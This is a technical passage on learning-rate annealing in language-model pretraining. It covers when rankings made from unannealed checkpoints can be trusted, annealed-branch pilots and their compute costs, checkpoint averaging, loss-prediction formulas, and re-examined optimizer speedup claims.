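Unannealed rankings are sometimes right. To find out how long warmup should last, Topollai and Choromanska ranked different warmup lengths at a constant learning rate, then checked whether annealing changed the ranking. They used a 100-million-parameter model with six peak learning rates and up to five warmup lengths for each, and started branches at five points in training. Each branch lowered the learning rate to zero over 5,000 steps, and 128 branches finished.

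In the table, regret is the loss added by choosing the warmup before annealing instead of after. For each peak learning rate, it is the annealed loss of the warmup that was best before annealing, minus the lowest annealed loss of any warmup.

| Annealing starts at step | Pairs that kept their order | Peak rates whose best warmup stayed the same | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
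| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0014 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0016 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |

In total, 202 of 223 pairs kept their order, a rank correlation of about 0.8 (Kendall's tau), where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The mistakes also did little harm. Elsewhere in the study, a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps was about 0.014 worse than the best choice, a gap several times larger than the average regret in any row. With only one random seed, some of the reversals could be chance, but they had a pattern: where annealing changed the best warmup, mostly at higher peak rates, the new best was longer.

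Topollai and Choromanska conclude that constant-rate comparisons are reliable for choosing a warmup, which seems right, though their test was an easy one. The arms in each comparison had the same peak rate, data, batch size and optimizer, and had all finished warming up at least 2,000 steps before the branch began. In the bowl model, the gain from annealing depends on the current learning rate and the gradient noise, and nothing in the set-up made either differ much between arms. The annealing test did not cover the harder question of whether the ranking of different peak rates survives, so the study's finding that long warmups make high peak rates competitive rests on unannealed losses. If the OpenEuroLLM pattern applies here, annealing should strengthen that finding.

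Optimizers are a harder test, because their loss curves can cross late in training. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, compared nine optimizers on the artificial problem of reconstructing a simple 40-by-40 matrix from 462 measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements exactly. Each optimizer's score is the distance between its answer and the original matrix, as a fraction of the original's size.

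Singh predicted that four optimizers whose updates don't depend on the choice of internal coordinates would beat five that treat each coordinate separately. With the same cosine schedule for all nine, the first group scored between 0.000 and 0.286 and the second between 0.425 and 0.573. Four of the nine (plain gradient descent, Adam, an Adam variant with one shared step size, and Shampoo) could also fit the data at a constant learning rate, and they ranked in the same order with and without decay.

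The exception was signum, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its averaged gradient. At a constant learning rate it scored 0.009, apparently one of the best results. But its training loss was stuck at 0.05, because steps that never shrink can't settle on a solution. With cosine decay, the training loss fell below 0.0000001 and the score worsened to 0.445. A much longer anneal then brought it close to a perfect score. Signum's ranking went from near the top to near the bottom and back, though Singh changed only how the run ended.

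An annealing gain can also be negative when the score isn't the loss. With Signum, annealing improved the fit to the measurements but moved the answer further from the truth. The ranking condition still applies to such scores, including safety benchmarks, but a researcher can't assume that annealing will improve them whenever it improves the loss.

### Which interventions are suspect

An unannealed ranking is suspect when the intervention changes the noise in the weights or the learning rate at which the model can train stably. The clearest cases are changes to the peak learning rate, batch size or optimizer. Rankings of methods that stabilise training, such as limits on gradient size or extra normalisation layers, are also suspect, because these methods may only help at higher learning rates.

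Changes to the data or the training objective can alter the noise less visibly. A safety penalty calculated on a few examples per batch adds a noisy term to the gradient. Training on deliberately corrupted inputs probably adds noise too, while mixing in many near-identical refusals might reduce it. None of the studies above measured these cases, so the direction of each effect is a guess.

A ranking is more likely to survive annealing when the arms differ only in something that ended long before the comparison, such as the length of warmup at a fixed peak learning rate. Even then, small leads can reverse.

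The arm with more noise or a higher learning rate usually gains more from annealing, so an unannealed comparison is biased against it. If that arm is already ahead, annealing will probably widen its lead. If the quieter arm is ahead, the ranking needs to be tested, because annealing may reverse it. In the ArchSpace runs, for example, a quieter arm with a peak learning rate of 0.0008 led before annealing and finished last.

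Poor tuning has a similar effect. In *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization*, Attia and Koren (2025) analysed convex problems in which the learning rate is wrong by a factor of ρ. With a constant rate, their upper bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to ρ. With a rate that decays to zero as a polynomial of degree p, it grows only as ρ^(1/(2p+1)). For linear decay this is a cube root, so an eightfold error in the rate doubles the bound instead of multiplying it by eight. These are worst-case guarantees, and neural networks aren't convex, but the results suggest that a carefully tuned new method will look better against a badly tuned baseline before annealing than after it.

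### A pilot with annealed branches

Researchers who have enough compute to anneal every arm should do so, and then they don't need the ranking condition. (The next section covers how much compute this takes.) A pilot is for studies with too many arms to anneal, such as a comparison of twenty data mixtures. The researchers anneal branches from a few existing checkpoints, measure the gains, and use the spread of the gains to decide which leads between unannealed checkpoints to trust.

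Suppose annealing improves the scores of four pilot arms by 0.079, 0.081, 0.084 and 0.097. The largest difference is 0.018, so any lead above 0.018 among these arms survives annealing, while a lead of 0.01 may not. The threshold is only an estimate for the other sixteen arms. Four similar arms would give too low a threshold, so the pilot should include the two leaders and the arms whose gains are most likely to be unusual, such as the one with the noisiest data or the highest learning rate.

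Random variation sets a limit on what the pilot can detect. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss at their best settings. Nearly all of it came from the random starting weights and the order of the data, and very little from the limited size of the validation set. If each arm has n seeds, the standard error of the difference between two average losses is

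0.0027 · √(2/n)

With one seed per arm, the standard error of the lead is 0.0038, so a lead of 0.03 is clear. A lead of 0.005 needs about three seeds per arm to exceed two standard errors. Seed-to-seed variation was up to three times larger at high learning rates or small batch sizes, and with three times the variation, a lead of 0.005 would need about 21 seeds per arm. Measured gains from annealing should vary somewhat less than final losses, because the losses before and after annealing come from the same trunk and part of the seed's effect cancels.

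The branches should use the same annealing length and shape as the runs whose ranking the researchers want to predict. Signum shows why length matters. Shape may matter less. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that many decay shapes do about equally well if the learning rate falls fast enough at the end, but slower decay can leave the final loss higher. In that model, the best shape depends only on how the effect of earlier noise fades, not on what is being learned. An intervention that changes the noise could therefore need a different shape from the baseline's, and researchers can check this in a pilot by trying a second shape on both arms.

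Gains also change during training, so one branching point isn't enough. In the warmup study, choosing the warmup from checkpoints at 8,000 steps gave the right answer every time, but choosing from those at 16,000 steps did so only half the time. Branching at two widely separated points shows whether the difference between the arms' gains is growing. If the arms might do best at different learning rates, each needs branches from trunks at two or more rates, and the researchers should choose between the rates by annealed loss.

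A threshold based on a pilot with small models will probably be too low for large ones, because gains in the OpenEuroLLM study grew with model size, and the differences between gains may grow too. At least one pair of annealed branches should come from models of the size the final claim covers.

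## Producing an annealed endpoint for every arm

Trunks and branches make it affordable to anneal every arm at several lengths. Suppose researchers want to compare two arms at data ratios of 1×, 2×, 4× and 8×, with the last 20% of each budget spent on annealing. For each arm, they

1. warm up and then train a trunk at a constant learning rate until 6.4×, which is 80% of the largest budget
2. save checkpoints at 0.8×, 1.6×, 3.2× and 6.4×, including the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights
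3. start a branch from each checkpoint and lower its learning rate to zero over the rest of that budget, on the text the trunk would have processed next
4. score the ends of the four branches and nothing else.

If they later want a 16× endpoint, they resume the trunk from its 6.4× checkpoint, not from the end of the 8× branch. Hägele and colleagues warn that raising the learning rate of an annealed model makes its loss spike, and that the model recovers slowly.

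### What it costs

Call the budgets D₁ to D_k, the largest one D_max, and the share of each budget spent on annealing f. The trunk costs (1 − f)·D_max and each branch costs f times its budget, so

total cost = (1 − f)·D_max + f·(D₁ + … + D_k)

Separate cosine runs require total training equal to the sum of the budgets. In the example above, that is 15 units per arm, compared with 9.4 for the trunk and branches.

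| Budgets | Annealing share | Separate cosine runs | Trunk and branches | Cost relative to cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 20% | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 20% | 15 | 9.4 | 63% |
| 10, 15, 20, 25 | 10% | 70 | 29.5 | 42% |
| 1, 2, 3, … 100 | 10% | 5,050 | 595 | 12% |

The third row uses the spacing that Hägele and colleagues assumed when they estimated how much compute the Chinchilla experiments would have needed with this method. They got 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³, which is also 42% of the original compute. In their own experiments, with budgets of 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, they report saving about half (the formula gives a 40% saving). The last row comes from *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024).

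The saving depends mostly on how the budgets are spaced. If each is double the last, they sum to less than twice the largest, so the saving stays below 40% when annealing takes 20% of each budget. There is no saving with a single budget.

When an arm's four endpoints branch from one trunk, they share its starting weights and most of its data order, so an arm that got lucky at 1× may well be lucky at 8× too. Four wins from one pair of trunks are therefore weaker evidence than four from separate runs.

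The endpoints also share a learning rate, though the best constant rate falls as runs get longer. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, tuning the peak rate for each schedule. A warmup-stable-decay run finished with a loss 0.84% higher than a run that decayed linearly to zero from the end of warmup. Such a gap is harmless to the comparison if it is the same in both arms, but it will be larger at the longest training lengths for an arm whose best rate falls faster. Training a second trunk at half the learning rate would show whether this is happening. This doubles the compute, though a fair set of cosine runs would need the same tuning.

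### How long to anneal

Hägele and colleagues varied the length of the annealing phase for a 124-million-parameter model. The annealed runs outperformed the cosine schedule when annealing took between 10% and 20% of all steps, and going above 20% helped little more. The absolute number of annealing steps also seems to matter. In a run of 200,000 steps, annealing for only 10,000 (5%) nearly matched the cosine schedule.

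These figures come from transformers, the standard architecture for language models. With a convolutional network, an older design for images, Belloni and colleagues had to spend at least 35% of all steps on annealing to match a cosine schedule. Comparing architectures with a standard 20% annealing phase could therefore leave one of them only partly annealed.

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* suggests that the best annealing length also depends on the task. In its simplified model, the best schedule for an easy task lowers the learning rate from the start. For a hard task, the best schedule holds the highest stable rate for most of the run, and the share left for annealing shrinks as the run gets longer. If real networks behave like this, an intervention that makes the data easier to learn could change how long its arm should anneal.

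### Which shape

Let x be the fraction of the annealing phase completed. Linear annealing sets the learning rate to (1 − x) times the peak, and an alternative called 1-sqrt sets it to (1 − √x) times the peak. Halfway through, the linear rate is 50% of the peak and the 1-sqrt rate is 29%.

Hägele and colleagues found that 1-sqrt annealing consistently beat linear, by more in longer runs. Tissue and colleagues showed that the ranking of annealing shapes depends on the setting, contrary to what Hägele and colleagues had claimed. In runs of 50,000 steps, 1-sqrt beat a cosine-shaped anneal when annealing took 10% of the run, but lost to it when annealing took 50%. A learning rate that falls quickly removes noise early but makes less forward progress, and the lost progress outweighs the benefit when annealing takes half the run.

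Dremov and colleagues describe the choice of annealing shape as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a review of optimization methods, explains that they annealed copies of one checkpoint on differently ordered data and compared the results with a better model that had trained for longer. Keeping the learning rate high during annealing made the copies differ more from each other (higher variance) but brought them closer on average to the better model (lower bias). The best shapes balanced the two. An arm with a high-variance shape will therefore need more seeds.

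They also found that AdamW's settings during annealing matter about as much as the shape of the learning rate decay. The main one is β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates, and values close to 0.9999 worked best. A team that retunes β₂ for its own method but leaves the baseline at the usual 0.95 gives its method an advantage that won't show on a plot of the learning rate.

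### How far to lower the rate

A final learning rate of 10% of the peak is usually too high. Bergsma and colleagues found that at 20 tokens per parameter, decay to zero beat decay to 10% by 0.77% when each used its best peak rate. At 200 tokens per parameter, the gap was 1.6%. At only 2 tokens per parameter, decay to 10% did better at every peak rate, so a very short pilot run can lead to the wrong choice of final rate.

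*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that a learning-rate floor of 10% of the peak is much too high, but it did not find that zero is best. With a 210-million-parameter model, the best floor was 1% of the peak for the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, and 0.1% for linear decay. Using the same floor for every arm probably matters more than the choice between 1% and zero.

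### How one fixed choice can favour an arm

Even the same floor for every arm can decide the result. Here are the final losses that Bergsma and colleagues report for their 610-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, with linear decay over the whole run:

| Peak learning rate | No decay | Decay to 10% | Decay to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | **2.711** | 2.635 | 2.633 |
| 0.001 | 2.722 | 2.600 | 2.590 |
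| 0.002 | 2.768 | **2.591** | 2.573 |
| 0.004 | 2.850 | 2.606 | **2.571** |
| 0.008 | 3.035 | 2.667 | 2.605 |

The best peak learning rate is eight times higher with decay to zero than with no decay. Suppose a baseline becomes unstable above 0.001, a new method makes 0.004 stable, and each arm runs at its highest stable rate. The baseline wins by 0.006 if both arms decay to 10% of peak, but the new method wins by 0.019 if both decay to zero. The arms share a schedule in each comparison, but decay to 10% leaves more noise in the arm with the higher peak rate.

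Optimizers also differ in the schedule that suits them. In the same benchmark, Muon, a recent optimizer, did best with warmup-stable-decay, AdamW and most others with cosine, and a few with linear decay. The gaps were usually worth less than 5% of the compute, but that was sometimes enough to change a ranking. One competitor could beat AdamW when AdamW used warmup-stable-decay, for example. (Some of these preferences may come from tuning, since the team tuned each optimizer for cosine and set the other schedules from those results.)

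*Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which the need for annealing depends on the optimizer. In a simple model where the gradient noise is proportional to the gradient, plain gradient descent needs no annealing because its steps shrink by themselves near the minimum. An optimizer that rescales its steps can need annealing under the same loss and noise.

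A reasonable default is to anneal the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of each budget. If the arms differ in optimizer, architecture or peak learning rate, the leading arms should each get a second branch with a different anneal length or shape. If this changes the ranking of the arms, the result depends on the schedule, and each arm should use the schedule that gives it the lowest annealed loss.

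### Averaging checkpoints instead of annealing

Branches cost compute, and researchers have looked for ways to do without them. The simplest is to average the weights of several checkpoints from the trunk, which the literature also calls merging. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show why this resembles annealing. Let θ₀ to θ_k be successive checkpoints, and let u_i be the change in the weights between θ_{i−1} and θ_i. If the average gives checkpoint j a weight c_j, and these weights sum to one, then

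average = θ₀ + w₁·u₁ + … + w_k·u_k, where w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + … + c_k

An early change is present in nearly every checkpoint, so it counts almost fully, while the last change is present only in the final checkpoint and counts least. With four equally weighted checkpoints, the three changes between them count for 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, as if the learning rate had been falling linearly. To imitate another decreasing schedule, one chooses the weights w_i on the changes and sets the checkpoint weights to c_i = w_i − w_{i+1}, with c_k = w_k and c₀ = 1 − w₁.

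Although the algebra is exact, averaging checkpoints only approximates annealing, because the trunk computed its updates at the full learning rate, from noisier positions than an annealing run would have visited. In the bowl model from the first section, averaging four well-separated checkpoints divides the noise by four, from 0.105 to 0.026, whereas annealing reduced it to 0.006. Averaging more checkpoints would cancel more noise, but it would also pull the model back towards older weights that are less far along the river.

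The results on real models are mixed:

- **Long-context training.** Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, averaged the last four checkpoints of constant-rate runs at 25 combinations of training budgets. The averages closely matched separately annealed runs, while single checkpoints were worse and noisier. The test was fairly easy, because an earlier training stage had already lowered the learning rate and the annealed runs only went down to 10% of what was left.
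- **Large language models.** *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging matched annealing after 250 billion further tokens. In the WSM experiments, a merged 16-billion-parameter model averaged 63.95 on benchmarks, against 62.67 for the annealed one, but had the higher loss (0.697 against 0.675). The team reported the best checkpoint for each method and tried several merging windows, which may have flattered merging a little.
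- **Very long runs.** The developers of NVIDIA's Nemotron models describe, in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), merging checkpoints throughout a run of 25 trillion tokens. This added 2 to 4 points to the average benchmark score during the constant-rate phase. On a smaller model, merging beat annealing over windows of about 500 billion tokens, but not over 1 or 1.5 trillion.
- **Other kinds of network.** Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Averaged checkpoints from a long run behaved much like the endpoints of shorter annealed runs. But replacing annealing altogether gave worse final results on every task except one, where the scores were too variable to tell. A window of about 1% of the training budget worked best.

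Averaging checkpoints is clearly good enough for monitoring a run. It takes almost no extra compute and is far less misleading than a raw checkpoint. The Nemotron developers estimate that it could replace trial annealing runs totaling about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of their pretraining compute.

Ranking arms is harder, because averaging has to fall short by the same amount for each arm. Hägele and colleagues compared averaging with cosine for models of 33 to 360 million parameters and found a fairly regular shortfall, about 0.02 in loss at a perplexity of 25. Models of different sizes would therefore mostly keep their order. Arms that differ in noise or learning rate are riskier to rank, because averaging has to compensate for both. A lead of 0.1 between averaged checkpoints is probably safe, but confirming a lead of 0.01 requires annealed branches. In the WSM result, merging did better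 than annealing on one measure and worse on the other, so an arm scored by merging should never be compared with one scored by annealing.

Averaging an annealed endpoint adds little. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping found that the benefit of averaging nearly disappeared once the learning rate had fallen to zero, and Tian and colleagues found no gain from combining averaging and annealing in either order.

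### Schedules that need no planned length

If averaging replaces annealing at every step, the whole run becomes a series of usable endpoints. Besides the constant rate with averaging mentioned earlier, Meterez and colleagues tested a rate that falls slowly as

r(t) = r_peak · √(α/(t + α))

where α is a constant to tune. Both use a running average whose memory grows with the run. One run of a 150-million-parameter model supplied results from 1× to 32×, and one run of a 300-million-parameter model from 1× to 16×. With either schedule, the losses stayed within about 0.01 of the separately tuned cosine runs. Warmup-stable-decay branches did about as well.

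However, the match depends on the batch size. With batches of 4,096 sequences instead of 256, the constant rate with averaging clearly beat cosine at every length beyond 1×. Large batches have little gradient noise, so lowering the rate mainly slows progress. If one arm uses larger batches or cleaner data than the other, averaging could make that arm look better than annealing would. The models also trained without weight decay, which most developers use.

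Schedule-free optimizers go further and let the average influence training. They keep fast-moving weights z and an average x, and compute each gradient at a point y between them:

y = (1 − β)·z + β·x

z_new = z − r·(update computed at y)

x_new = (1 − c)·x + c·z_new

Here β is typically 0.9 and c shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps. The model to score is x. The training loss is computed at y and is much higher than the loss at x, so judging the method by its training curve will underrate it.

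*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) reports that an improved version of the schedule-free optimizer reached the same loss as the best scheduled baseline in 31% less training time, for a 500-million-parameter model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter. Between 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, it had no advantage in final loss. The original version had performed worse than AdamW at large batch sizes, which Defazio fixed by restoring a form of momentum. Hägele and colleagues had earlier found that the original was very sensitive to its momentum settings, and that with one common choice the loss rose towards the end of training.

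All these schedules are good for monitoring. They are also fair for ranking arms if developers will train the final model the same way, because the averaged model is then the endpoint that matters. If the final model will use AdamW with annealing, the ranking comes from a different procedure, so developers need to use annealed branches to check any lead that is smaller than about 0.01 or is between arms with different batch sizes.

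### Predicting the annealed loss with a formula

Tissue and colleagues propose to calculate the annealed loss instead of measuring it. Their formula for the loss at step s is

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates so far, the same quantity that measures progress along the river in the toy model. S₂ measures annealing, and the loss responds to annealing with a delay. If the learning rate drops by an amount d, and n steps have passed by the end of the run (counting the step of the drop), that drop adds

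d·(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

to S₂, where λ is usually 0.999. A drop at the last moment therefore adds almost nothing, and a drop several thousand steps earlier adds nearly 1,000·d.

For a model with 594 million parameters (not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers), they fitted L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. Suppose this model trains for 16,000 steps at the peak rate and then anneals linearly to zero over 4,000 steps. (The formula treats warmup as if the rate were already at its peak.) Then

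S₁ = 16,000 × 0.0002 + 4,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6

S₂ = 0.151

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × 3.6^(−0.550) − 0.411 × 0.151 = 2.628 + 0.212 − 0.062 = 2.778

Annealing over the last 4,000 steps lowers the predicted loss by 0.076, from 2.854 to 2.778. If the run had stayed at the peak learning rate for all 20,000 steps, the predicted loss would be 2.828. Annealing for only the last 2,000 steps gives 2.787, slightly worse than annealing for 4,000.

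The formula works well for its intended purpose. Its inventors fitted it to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, and it predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs on other schedules with an average error of about 0.2%. They also found, as the OpenEuroLLM team later did, that larger models gain more from annealing, so they added a term for model size.

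Two successors refine the idea. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* needs at most three runs to fit. Its developers used it to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, and the result beat cosine. It held the rate constant and then lowered it roughly as (1 − x)^1.5, which at the halfway point is 35% of the peak. The functional scaling law, on which *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* builds, instead tracks the noise from each step. Write t_k for the sum of the learning rates up to step k. The loss above its minimum is then roughly

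S(t_k) + Σ K(t_k − t_j)·r_j²

summed over all earlier steps j. S describes what the model has still to learn. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate r_j, and K describes how the network forgets that noise as later learning rates add up. This equation holds only up to constant factors, so it is useful for designing schedules but can't separate two arms whose losses differ by a hundredth.

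Even the more precise formulas cannot rank arms from constant-rate trunks alone. Tissue and colleagues' constants hold for one model size, dataset, batch size and peak rate, so each arm needs its own fit. A constant-rate trunk contains no information about C, because S₂ is zero throughout. Suppose a second arm had the same L₀, A and α as the model above but a C of 0.5. The two trunks would have identical loss curves, yet the second arm would finish 0.013 lower after annealing. Researchers would have to anneal the second arm at least once to discover this difference.

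A formula can therefore replace some of an arm's branches but not all of them. With one or two annealed runs per arm, researchers can predict the loss at other budgets and decide where the next branch would be most informative. An average error of 0.2% is about 0.006 at a loss of 2.8, so predictions can also identify which arm has the lower loss when the gap is much larger than that. For smaller gaps, they are useful only for planning and monitoring.

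## Optimizers and efficiency methods: which speedups survive

Many papers claim that a new method trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual recipe. When other researchers repeated these comparisons and annealed every arm, most of the speedups shrank and some vanished. But they also tuned the baselines more thoroughly and tested larger models, so annealing explains only part of the correction.

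### Six methods on a fixed time budget

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, re-tested six ways of speeding up training:

- layer stacking, which trains a shallow network, copies its layers to double the depth, and carries on training
- layer dropping, which skips randomly chosen layers at each step
- selective backprop, which trains mainly on the examples with the highest loss
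- RHO loss, which picks examples that the model finds much harder than a small helper model does, and so avoids text that is merely noisy
- Lion, an optimizer that, like signum, uses only the sign of its averaged gradient
- Sophia, an optimizer that scales its steps by an estimate of the loss's curvature.

Kaddour and colleagues gave each method 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine. They converted steps to hours by timing an average step on that machine, so they could train on any hardware. They also required the learning-rate schedule to run in the same unit as the budget. With a 12-hour budget, the rate reaches its minimum at 12 hours, however many steps the method has completed. Otherwise, a baseline can still be mid-schedule when the new method finishes, an error they found in the papers behind four of the six methods (layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia).

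They trained two older kinds of language model, BERT and T5, and scored BERT on a set of language-understanding tasks (GLUE) and T5 on following written instructions. These are averages over three seeds:

| | BERT, 6 h | BERT, 12 h | BERT, 24 h | T5, 6 h | T5, 12 h | T5, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
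| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | | | |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | | | |
| Lion | 62.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

(Lion and Sophia used a different number format on BERT. The baseline scored almost the same in that format.)

The abstract's claim that the gains "vanish" against a fully annealed baseline understates how well layer stacking did in short runs. On T5, with both arms annealed, it scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12, so it was apparently more than twice as fast at that budget. Its lead shrank to 0.9 points at 12 hours, and by 24 hours it was 0.6 points behind. On BERT, it was ahead by 1.1 points at 24 hours, but that is only about 1.7 standard errors, and a second set of tasks showed practically no difference (58.7 against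 58.6). Layer stacking therefore seems to give short runs a real advantage that disappears with longer training. No other method clearly beat the baseline at any budget.

Kaddour and colleagues did not measure how much of the originally reported gains came from badly matched schedules. Some methods probably gave little benefit to begin with. In one experiment, the team ignored the time spent selecting examples so that selective backprop and RHO loss could take as many steps as the baseline. Selective backprop reached a validation loss of 2.23 and RHO loss reached 2.19, compared with 2.21 for the baseline. Sophia also showed no speedup when the time for its curvature estimates was not counted.

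The scores for Lion and Sophia are weaker evidence than the rest. Both had numerical failures in early trials, and Lion's 6-hour BERT score had a standard deviation of 13.7 points across seeds. These problems suggest unstable training more than slow training.

### How to measure a speedup

Optimizers got a much more careful test two years later. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven of them, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters at data ratios from 1× to 8×. (Kaiyue Wen also led the river-valley study.)

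The best-performing optimizers treat each layer's weights as a matrix, whereas AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon adjusts the averaged gradient for a weight matrix so that the result stretches its inputs about equally in every direction, which stops a few strong directions from dominating the step. Soap rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.

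The team tuned the optimizers in three phases. In the first, they varied one hyperparameter at a time (a setting researchers choose, such as the peak learning rate or batch size) for each of six combinations of model size and data ratio. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change did.

Next, they looked for hyperparameters that could keep one value at every scale without raising the loss by more than 0.0064. They fixed these and retuned only the others, in six more combinations. For Muon, only the learning rate needed retuning.

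Finally, they fitted a formula for how the best settings change with model size and training tokens, and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the formula, they ran a full sweep for AdamW at that size and 1×, which improved on the formula's settings by no more than 0.003.

To calculate speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at each model size:

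L(D) = a·D^(−b) + c

Here D is the amount of training data and a, b and c are constants. If a new optimizer reaches some loss with D_new tokens, solving the equation for that loss gives D_AdamW, the tokens that AdamW would need. Then

speedup = D_AdamW / D_new

Every loss in this calculation comes from the end of a run.

For example, AdamW's final losses at 1.2 billion parameters were 2.905, 2.836, 2.787 and 2.752 at data ratios of 1×, 2×, 4× and 8×. With D measured as a data ratio, these fit

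L(D) = 0.240·D^(−0.49) + 2.665

almost exactly. Muon's loss at 8× was 2.748. Setting L to 2.748 gives D^(−0.49) = 0.083/0.240 = 0.346, so D = 8.73 and the speedup is 8.73/8, or 1.09×.

Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters is small, but its exact size is uncertain because it is sensitive to very small differences in loss. If Muon's loss had been 0.003 higher, the speedup would have been 1.02×, and if it had been 0.003 lower, 1.18×. The tuning procedure ignored improvements smaller than 0.003, which is about one standard deviation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM study.

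The largest speedup in the study was about 1.4×. Matrix-based optimizers averaged about 1.3× on models with up to 520 million parameters, and the others averaged less than 1.2×. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1× for Muon, Soap and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum. The speedup no longer showed up in benchmark scores, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98 at 8×.

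For the smaller models, speedups grew with the data ratio. Muon did best at low ratios, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at 8×. Wen and colleagues also report that Soap beat Muon at 16×, but the losses in their appendix differ by only 0.001, which is too little to rank the two optimizers.

### Tuning, scale or schedule?

Wen and colleagues blame the inflated claims on poor tuning, small-scale tests and comparisons made before the end of training. Their evidence is strongest for tuning. Several papers that claimed a 2× speedup, including those on Sophia, MARS and Cautious AdamW, used an AdamW baseline similar to the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of about 0.0006. On a model of about 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by raising only that rate, so a badly chosen learning rate could account for an entire 2× claim.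 Soap's developers had tuned their baseline separately, and the 1.4× speedup they claimed was much closer to the 1.2× to 1.3× that Wen and colleagues found on models of 300 and 520 million parameters.

A more recent study shows that tuning can create a large false speedup even when both arms have finished the same schedule. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. Compared with ordinary Muon at shared settings, it appeared to save compute by a factor of 1.52. Once Xin had tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each arm, the factor was 1.03. The shared settings had too much weight decay for both arms, and ordinary Muon suffered more. (These models had only 1.9 million active parameters. The tuned lead grew slightly in models of up to 15 million, but those results come from one seed.)

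Scale matters separately. The fall in Muon's speedup from about 1.3× to 1.1× happened between annealed endpoints, so unannealed checkpoints can't have caused it.

There is less evidence on schedule state. Wen and colleagues show that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times during annealing, which is a good reason not to rank them beforehand. They also name two published comparisons that used unannealed models. One was part of the work in which Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported a 2× speedup for Muon. The other tested an optimizer called SPlus with a constant learning rate. But Moonshot's main experiments also gave AdamW a low learning rate, and Wen and colleagues don't estimate how much each problem contributed. Their study shows that unannealed comparisons can mislead, but not that they explain most of the lost speedup.

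Sophia shows how hard it is to tell afterwards what inflated a reported speedup. Kaddour and colleagues list its paper among those with the schedule error. Wen and colleagues think its comparison was mostly sound. They instead suspect the software, which did not fully shuffle the training text. This made high learning rates unstable, so AdamW's best rate in that software was unusually low. With proper shuffling, they found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

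Rankings can also flip before annealing starts. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with weight decay for the first 44% of the run and none afterwards. When the weight decay stopped, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without weight decay. Its loss fell below the other model's at 73% of training and finished 0.028 lower. The learning rate stayed constant until 90% of training, so annealing did not cause the flip.

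Smaller weights explain much of the delay. By the time weight decay stopped, the model's weight matrices had shrunk to 12–16% of their size in the other run. Muon takes steps of roughly fixed size, so smaller weights meant a higher effective learning rate. Part of the 0.26 deficit may therefore have been noise that annealing would remove. Annealing a branch from the 44% mark would show how much. But the benefit also needed time to build up, so annealing both runs early can't replace training them to their planned length.

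### A benchmark with a different ranking

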